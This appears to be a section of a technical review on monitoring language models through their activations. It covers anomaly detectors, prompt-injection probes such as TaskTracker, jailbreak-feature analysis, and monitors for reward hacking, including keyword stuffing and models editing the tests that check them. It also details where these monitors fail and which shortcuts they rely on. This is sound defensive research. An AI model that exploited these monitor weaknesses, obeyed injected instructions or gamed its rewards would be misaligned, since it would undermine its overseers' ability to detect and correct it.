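Choosing a different score for the same activations hardly helped. Johnston and colleagues computed each detector's AUROC for every combination of task and layer. The AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those for the count of never-seen sparse-autoencoder features. All these detectors did well where normal and faulty questions were far apart in the activations, and poorly elsewhere.

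Features that describe the model's process more directly gave different results from activations. For each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), Johnston and colleagues estimated how much the final answer would change if the head's output were replaced by its average. They fitted a detector to these estimated effects, and its results correlated at only 0.60 with those of the Mahalanobis distance on activations. On Mistral's sentence-implication task, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 with the effects and 0.513 with the activations.

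This somewhat supports Christiano's distinction, since activations can look ordinary while the way they lead to an answer does not. Across all tasks, however, the effects did no better than activations on Mistral and worse on Llama, and combining the two brought no improvement.

Unlabeled test data helped more. A detector with access to a whole batch of new questions before scoring any of them can find directions in which the batch varies more than the trusted data does. Such a method raised the average AUROC from 0.816 to 0.936 on Mistral and from 0.741 to 0.791 on Llama. On Mistral's sentiment task, it reached 0.975. The activations for that task therefore contained the relevant information, but the ordinary detector didn't identify which direction mattered. However, faulty answers were common in these batches. If the model used the faulty rule on only one question in 10,000, that question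 would barely affect the variance of the batch.

### An unusual conversation or an unusual way of answering

MOOD and the quirky-model experiments define a bad input differently. In MOOD, it is a conversation in which the assistant misbehaves, so an alarm on a harmless but unfamiliar conversation counts as a false alarm. In the quirky-model experiments, it is any question with a name from the second group, even if the faulty rule gives the correct answer. Detection was about equally good whether the faulty rule's answer was correct or not. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.828 when the answer was correct and 0.790 when it was wrong.

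That fits the purpose of mechanistic anomaly detection, since a correct answer from a faulty rule is still a warning sign. But it doesn't show what the detector responds to. On modular addition, the detector reached an AUROC of 1.000 with the layers combined, even though Mistral's answers hardly depended on the name. It must have recognized the group of names rather than a change in how Mistral answered. Some of the other high scores could have the same cause.

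The quirky experiments have a clear advantage because the detector reads the same network that gives the answer. They are otherwise artificial, since the researchers deliberately trained the network to apply a faulty rule when a certain name appears in the question.

The numbers aren't comparable either. AUROC averages over all thresholds, while MOOD reports recall at one strict threshold. EleutherAI's best average AUROC on Mistral without access to the test batch was 0.87. If the scores for normal and bad inputs follow bell curves with equal spread, that corresponds to a recall of about 23% at an FPR of 1%, so the result may well be worse than MOOD's 45%.

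### Counting the features that a text activates

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to measure how unfamiliar a text was to a language model. They trained a small character-level model from scratch on simple children's stories without spelling mistakes, so they knew exactly what it had seen. When they added typing errors to its input, the number of active features in layer 6 of 8 rose steadily with the share of misspelled words. With an error in every word, the number was nearly 30% higher than with no errors.

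Their score combines two signs that a text is unfamiliar:

$$F(x)=\frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

$x$ is the activation and $\hat x$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, so the first term measures how badly the known features describe the activation. The constant $s$ is the median error on training data. In the second term, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which it is active. A feature has a weight of zero if it is active on half of the examples and about 4.6 if it is active on 1% of them.

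The average score was 527.9 on clean stories and 568.7 on the same stories with errors in half the words. With errors in only 20% of the words, the scores of clean and altered stories overlapped considerably.

Typing errors also make larger models less accurate. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words in the questions had an error. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. In Llama, the number of active features at layer 19 rose with the number of errors, but this shows only that typing errors cause both effects. A useful monitor would give higher scores to the altered questions Llama got wrong than to the half it still answered correctly, and these averages don't show whether the feature count does that.

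Suresh and colleagues also found almost no correlation (below 0.09) between their score and the Mahalanobis distance. This figure and the 0.99 that Johnston and colleagues found can both be true, because they describe different comparisons. The 0.99 means that two detectors succeed on the same tasks and layers, whereas the figure below 0.09 means that two scores rank individual texts differently within one set of misspelled stories. Johnston and colleagues also counted only never-seen features.

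A test on jailbreaks comes closer to unintended behavior. Suresh and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 9,938 jailbreak prompts, of which 46% succeeded. Because all the prompts were attacks, differences between successful and unsuccessful ones can't come from how attacks differ from ordinary requests. At the last token of the prompt, successful jailbreaks activated more features in total. They also activated more of the 100 features most correlated with success, averaging 10.2 compared with 5.3 for unsuccessful ones, though this is partly because the researchers selected the features for that correlation.

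They used the finding to change the model instead of monitoring it. Further training pulled the features of successful jailbreaks toward the average for unsuccessful ones. On 1,988 new prompts, the share of successful attacks fell from 46% to 7%, while accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.09%.

### Requests outside an assistant's job

Developers sometimes want to catch unfamiliar requests even when they are harmless. For example, a company that builds an assistant for banking questions may want it to turn away requests for recipes. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) built a detector for this purpose that needs only examples of suitable requests.

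At each layer of Gemma 2, they average the sparse-autoencoder features over the tokens, drop features that are common in all kinds of text, and keep the ten strongest. They then count which features at one layer tend to accompany which features at the next. Ten features at one layer and ten at the next form 100 pairs. If $q_{ij}$ is the estimated probability that feature $j$ follows feature $i$, the score for the step to layer $\ell$ is the average over these pairs:

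$$a_\ell=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{\text{pairs }(i,j)}\log\frac{1}{q_{ij}}.$$

The final score is the average over layers. A request is suspicious if its features follow one another in ways that are rare among suitable requests, even if each feature is common.

Texts on the same subject shared the most features in the middle layers, but the links between layers added information. In a simplified version of the detector, checking features one layer at a time gave an average AUROC of 0.845, and checking pairs of features from neighboring layers gave 0.916. Using three layers did not improve the result further.

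The main alternative to the layer-based detector compares the probability that a language model assigns to a request before and after further training on suitable requests. This method was nearly perfect when the suitable texts were discussion posts and the unsuitable ones were film reviews or other quite different texts. The layer-based detector reached an AUROC between 0.917 and 0.988, depending on the texts and the model. The table gives the AUROC when suitable and unsuitable requests come from the same collection and differ only in subject or purpose.

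| Collection | Layer links, 2B model | Rival, 2B model | Layer links, 9B model | Rival, 9B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News topics (AGNews, four splits) | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Assistant requests (ROSTD) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Assistant requests (SNIPS) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Assistant requests of 150 kinds (CLINC150) | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The detector did worst on CLINC150, where the suitable requests cover 150 narrow purposes, from banking to mechanical instructions. Shaheen and Mendelson explain that the features are too coarse to keep so many purposes apart. The variety of suitable requests is probably also a problem, because it makes almost any combination of features look normal. A general-purpose assistant has an even wider range of normal requests.

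They also report that sparse-autoencoder features work much better than raw activations, with AUROCs of 0.912 and 0.753 on the news topics. But for the raw activations they kept only the positions of the 32 strongest numbers in each, which discards most of the information. They didn't compare their detector with a Mahalanobis distance on the same layers.

Some of its apparent mistakes are reasonable. When business news was the suitable subject, the technology articles it accepted with the most confidence included one about higher profits at Intel, the chip maker. The collection labels that article as technology, but an assistant for business news should probably answer questions about it.

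## Language-model probes trained for a named problem

An anomaly detector flags any unusual activations, harmless or not. A developer who knows which failure to look for can instead train a probe on labeled examples to detect signs of that failure in the activations. Labels can help a lot because, as in the earlier example with 512 directions, they show which direction in the activations matters. But the probe must also generalize under the shift, because the direction it learned from its training examples may no longer indicate the failure on unfamiliar inputs.

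### Subtracting the user's task

Assistants built on language models often read text by strangers, such as web pages and emails. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in that text, and the model may carry it out as if the user had given it. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, call this departure from the user's request task drift. Their detector, TaskTracker, works in four steps:

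1. Give the model only the user's task, in a template that asks it to list the requests it is about to carry out. Record the activation at the last token, before the model writes anything.
2. Give it the task together with the retrieved text, in the same template, and record the activation at the same place.
3. Subtract the first activation from the second.
4. Classify the difference with a linear probe trained on clean texts and texts with an injected instruction.

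The subtraction removes most of what is specific to the user's request. Suppose asking for a translation sets one number in the activation to 5, asking for a summary sets it to −5, and reading an injected instruction adds 2. A clean translation gives 5 and a summary with an injection gives −3, so no threshold on the raw number catches every injection without flagging clean translations. After subtraction, clean texts give 0 and injections give 2, whatever the user asked for.

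Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the probe on encyclopedia paragraphs with harmless injected tasks, such as trivia questions. They tested it on jailbreaks, malicious requests and programming tasks, none of which were in the training data. The table gives the AUROC by layer. For the last column, the clean texts contained the same questions as the injections, but phrased as a natural part of the text ("you may be wondering...").

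| Layer | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Phi-3 3.8B | Phi-3 3.8B, natural questions in clean texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.701 | 0.738 | 0.668 | 0.724 | 0.618 |
| 7 | 0.984 | 0.955 | 0.968 | 0.997 | 0.577 |
| 15 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.989 |
| 23 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| 31 | 0.999 | 0.972 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.994 |

On the main test, a probe on layer 7 of Phi-3 looks as good as one on any later layer. The last column suggests that the layer 7 probe mostly detects the presence of a question, while probes on layers 15 and above distinguish a question in the text from an instruction to the model. Very late layers can be worse, though. In Llama 3 70B, the AUROC falls to 0.933 at the last of its 80 layers.

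On a private collection with longer documents, other languages, encoded text and tool use, the probe for Phi-3 14B scored 0.934 before retraining and 0.989 after.

A TaskTracker alarm means that the model has read an instruction, not necessarily that it obeyed it. In a second version of the detector, which learns a distance between the two recordings, scores were about equally high whether or not the model carried out the injected task. Conversations that the user wanted summarized scored about halfway between clean and poisoned texts, because they are full of instructions to someone else. Firmly telling the model to ignore those instructions brought the score down to the clean level. So the score depends on how the model treats an instruction, but it doesn't reliably separate successful attacks from failed ones.

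### Probes that learned the dataset

Fomin (2026) objects in *When Benchmarks Lie* that TaskTracker's test never held out a whole dataset. The objection is only partly fair, since some of the documents and all of the attack collections in the test were new. But Abdelnabi and colleagues assembled the training and test examples in the same way.

Fomin trained linear probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, then retrained them with each dataset left out in turn and tested them on the omitted dataset. These probes read a single activation, without TaskTracker's subtraction, so the results don't measure TaskTracker's performance.

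| Model | AUROC, all datasets in training | AUROC, tested dataset left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Most of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe can do well by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. Another linear classifier identified the source dataset from Llama's activations 89% of the time. The Llama probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of new emails from the energy company Enron when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't.

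Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, changed accuracy on the left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. Removing the directions that identify the dataset did the most harm, probably because some of those directions also help identify attacks. The best layer also varied between datasets.

The probe still beat a Mahalanobis baseline by 5.8 points in accuracy on the left-out datasets, so labels from related attacks helped on unfamiliar ones. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a steeper drop on a different task. A standard probe trained on one collection of math problems had an AUROC of only 0.630 on another. Describing each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples raised the AUROC to 0.753.

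### Probes that learned the conversation

Probes can learn other shortcuts when the model is an agent that uses tools. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied six open models in AgentDojo, a simulation of banking, office, chat and travel software. Probes are usually trained to distinguish moments when the agent has just read an injection from other moments in attacked runs. Injections arrive at predictable points and make the text longer, so position and length help identify them. A classifier that used only seven measures of position and length, with no data from the model, reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for standard probes.

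To separate the injection from these cues, Kale and Vishwanath built matched cases for each attack. A clean twin is the same moment of the same task without the injection. A look-alike has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They also inserted harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. The table gives the median percentage of cases flagged, where a probe flags a case if its probability is above 0.5. A "matched" probe was trained on data that included clean twins and look-alikes.

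| Case | Standard, familiar software | Matched, familiar software | Standard, new software | Matched, new software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean twin | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Harmless look-alike | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instruction | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Attack in plain text | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |

The matched examples removed most of the false alarms, but in new software the probe also missed many plain-text attacks. Part of the improvement came from fitting the classifier differently. With the fitting method held fixed, the matched examples cut false alarms on clean counterparts in familiar software from 59% to 17%.

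Which probe does better depends on the threshold. When Kale and Vishwanath set it so that 1% of normal tool outputs from the training software exceeded it, the matched probe caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in new software, and the standard probe caught 80%. When they set it using the new software's own normal traffic, the matched probe caught 74% and the standard probe caught 87%. Most clean twins score below a strict threshold, so a probe can still rely on the shortcut without flagging most of them.

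TaskTracker's subtraction should reduce the position shortcut, because both recordings come from the same conversation. It would have less effect on the formatting and length shortcuts, because those are properties of the retrieved text and remain after the subtraction. Kale and Vishwanath didn't test the subtraction.

### High-stakes conversations

Some developers train probes to detect a broader condition than an attack. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's output, such as medical or investment advice, could have serious consequences. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, about 8,000 in all. The researchers removed those that a simple word count could classify too easily.

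Their preferred probe reads layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B, a layer they chose by cross-validation on an early version of the probe. If $a_j$ is the activation at token $j$, the probe computes

$$s=\sum_j w_j\,(v\cdot a_j),\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{q\cdot a_j}}{\sum_k e^{q\cdot a_k}} .$$

Training sets a direction $v$, which measures how high the stakes look at each token, and a direction $q$, which determines that token's weight. The words "research purposes", for example, have low stakes but a large weight, so they can outweigh an alarming word elsewhere in the sentence.

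The best probes for detecting high-stakes conversations had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six datasets unlike the training data, including medical records and attempts to provoke harmful answers. They matched language-model classifiers with 8 to 12 billion weights while using about a millionth of the computation, because they reuse activations the monitored model has already produced. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. The test data were also cleaner than real traffic because the researchers had discarded ambiguous conversations.

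Single words caused some of the probe's errors. For example, it flagged a question about picking up a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question with "emergency" deleted. It also gave lower scores to dangerous requests that were phrased as jokes or came after a harmless request. McKenzie and colleagues report that 32 labeled examples from the deployment setting raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97.

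This probe detects high-stakes situations, and most high-stakes conversations go well. An alarm is therefore a reason to check the answer more carefully, but only weak evidence that the model is misbehaving.

### Short training prompts, long real ones

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but real prompts can contain entire codebases and run to a million tokens. The table shows how the probes did on very long prompts.

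| Probe | Attacks missed | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted, as in the formula above | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted within 10-token windows, highest window kept | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted in training, highest tokens kept in use | 0.0% | 44.0% |

This is the dilution problem from pooling, and taking the maximum again causes false alarms on long harmless prompts. The 10-token windows smooth out single-token scores and avoid most of them. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much.

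McKenzie and colleagues found that taking the maximum worked less well than averaging over the whole conversation. The two results are compatible, because an attack request can be a single sentence within a large amount of code, while the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it.

The windowed probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Passing the uncertain 8% of prompts to a language model reduced the overall error below that of the probe or the language model alone. Google uses probes based on this work in Gemini.

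### Reward hacking during generation

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, look for misbehavior in the model's own answer, whereas the monitors described so far check the input. The misbehavior is reward hacking, which means exploiting the rule that scores an answer without doing the task, for example by stuffing an essay with the keywords that a grader counts.

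To build a monitor for reward hacking, researchers fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. They recorded activations in the last four layers while both versions answered the same prompts, converted the activations into sparse-autoencoder features, and trained a linear classifier for each layer to tell the versions apart. The monitor averages the classifiers' probabilities over tokens and layers, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 0.5.

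Wilhelm and colleagues then tested the monitor on versions whose fine-tuning data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward hacking. The monitor's average score generally rose with that share. They report F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.95 on these mixed versions, using GPT-4o's judgment of each answer as the truth.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often each version cheated. If 80% of a model's answers are hacks, a monitor that flags every answer has an F1 of 0.89. The training labels also described the model version rather than the individual answer, so the classifiers may recognize the fine-tuning itself, even on answers where the model behaves well. Wilhelm and colleagues report a score of 1.000 on the ordinary version, which suggests few or no false alarms there. However, they give no false positive rate, and the monitor's training data included activations from that version.

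When a model reasons before answering, the monitor averages its score over the reasoning only, so it can raise an alarm before the final answer. Otherwise, it can raise one only after the whole answer is complete. Earlier alarms would need a different rule for each model, because the score peaked early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's.

*hacktrace* (2026) gives a stricter measurement for models that write code. At a false positive rate of 1%, a probe based on its highest-scoring tokens caught 92% of shortcuts overall, but only 71% on problems where the model could edit the tests that check its code. Among passing solutions to those problems, the probe scored 0.906 and a simple flag for whether the model edited the test file scored 0.884, a difference within the margin of error.

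### Checking that the usual mechanism still works

A probe trained on right and wrong answers may use any feature that happened to accompany errors. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses only features that the model needs to solve the task. In one task, the model must decide whether an item's price lies between two limits. A correct method is to compare the price with each limit and answer yes if it passes both comparisons.

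To find where Llama 3 8B stores the result of one comparison, they search for directions $Q$ in a layer's activation that can be swapped between questions. They take the activation $r_{\text{base}}$ from one question and replace its part along $Q$ with the part from another question's activation, $r_{\text{new}}$:

$$r=(I-Q^\top Q)\,r_{\text{base}}+Q^\top Q\,r_{\text{new}} .$$

For example, if $Q$ selects the first of two numbers, combining (−1, 4) with (1, −2) gives (1, 4). The search keeps the directions for which the swap changes the model's answer as the two-comparison method predicts.

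The resulting test is called counterfactual simulation. Suppose the model says that the price of a $7 item is between $5 and $10. If it used the usual method, the directions for the upper limit should hold "below the limit". Inserting that part of the activations into the model's run on an old question about a $12 item, with the same limits, should change the answer from no to yes. The monitor repeats this with several old questions that the model answered correctly. The more often the answer changes as predicted, the more likely the model's answer about the $7 item is to be right.

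Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's confidence and with an ordinary probe at the last token of the prompt. Both the probe and the search for $Q$ used only familiar questions. The table gives the AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones after a change that left the task the same. For confidence, it shows the best of four versions.

| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
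| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price limits, another currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Which person a sentence refers to, another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts, different worked examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Instruction about Harry Potter questions, rephrased | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

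The ordinary probe had reached 0.955 on familiar price questions, so a change of currency format removed most of its usefulness. Counterfactual simulation performed best on 8 of the 10 changes tested. Its lead was small on the exam, where the questions share little except their format and researchers know only a small part of the mechanism. On the price task, checking the answer itself gave the 0.856, while checking the probabilities of the first few words gave only 0.624.

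The method resembles Christiano's proposal to check whether the normal explanation of an answer still holds. Researchers supply the explanation by hand, which limits the method to narrow tasks, and each check requires running the model many times. Value probing, a variant that needs less computation, trains a classifier to read the stored result and treats an unclear reading as a warning, but it was usually less accurate.

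The method would also have trouble with the CoinRun agent. If "go right" is the mechanism behind the agent's success in training, that mechanism operates the same way when the coin has moved, so the check would not detect a problem. Nobody has tried it, but a researcher who assumed the mechanism was "go to the coin" might learn more, because the search for directions that store the coin's position as a goal should fail before deployment.

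Ordinary probes sometimes keep working when the input changes but the task stays the same. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe that detects when a model confuses which facts in a text belong together. On all six models tested, the probe remained better than the model's confidence at detecting these errors when the text had new vocabulary, new filler or more interference.

### Choosing a probe, an anomaly detector or both

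The choice depends mainly on whether the developer has examples of the failure and how much the inputs will change.

| Situation | Monitor |
| --- | --- |
| Examples of the failure and closely matched harmless cases, with stable inputs | Probe |
| No examples, or a failure that nobody can describe in advance | Anomaly detector |
| Examples exist, but inputs will change in unknown ways | Both |
| One narrow task with a known mechanism | Counterfactual simulation, if the computing cost is acceptable |
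| A check of the text or files works equally well | That check, without activations |

Before relying on a probe, a developer should test it on an entire data source left out of training and on clean twins and look-alikes, and compare it with a classifier that sees only length and position. The developer should also check the threshold separately after every model update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that measuring the false positive rate on trusted harmless prompts exposed most of the updates that damaged a probe, while checking whether the probe still ranked prompts correctly missed most of them. A general test for changed activations also caught most of the damaging updates, but it flagged about half of the updates that did no damage.

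When a probe and an anomaly detector run together, it is safer to keep their alarms separate. Feng and colleagues combined a safety classifier with a distance measure, which caught more unfamiliar misbehavior than the classifier alone but flagged nearly all harmless Swahili conversations. A probe alarm can justify pausing the model if someone has also tested the effect of pausing. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 whose interventions could make an agent less successful. An alarm from the anomaly detector alone should send the input to a person or a second model, because it mainly means that the input is outside the range where anyone has tested the probe. Once labeled, these inputs can go into the probe's training data, where even a few dozen may help.
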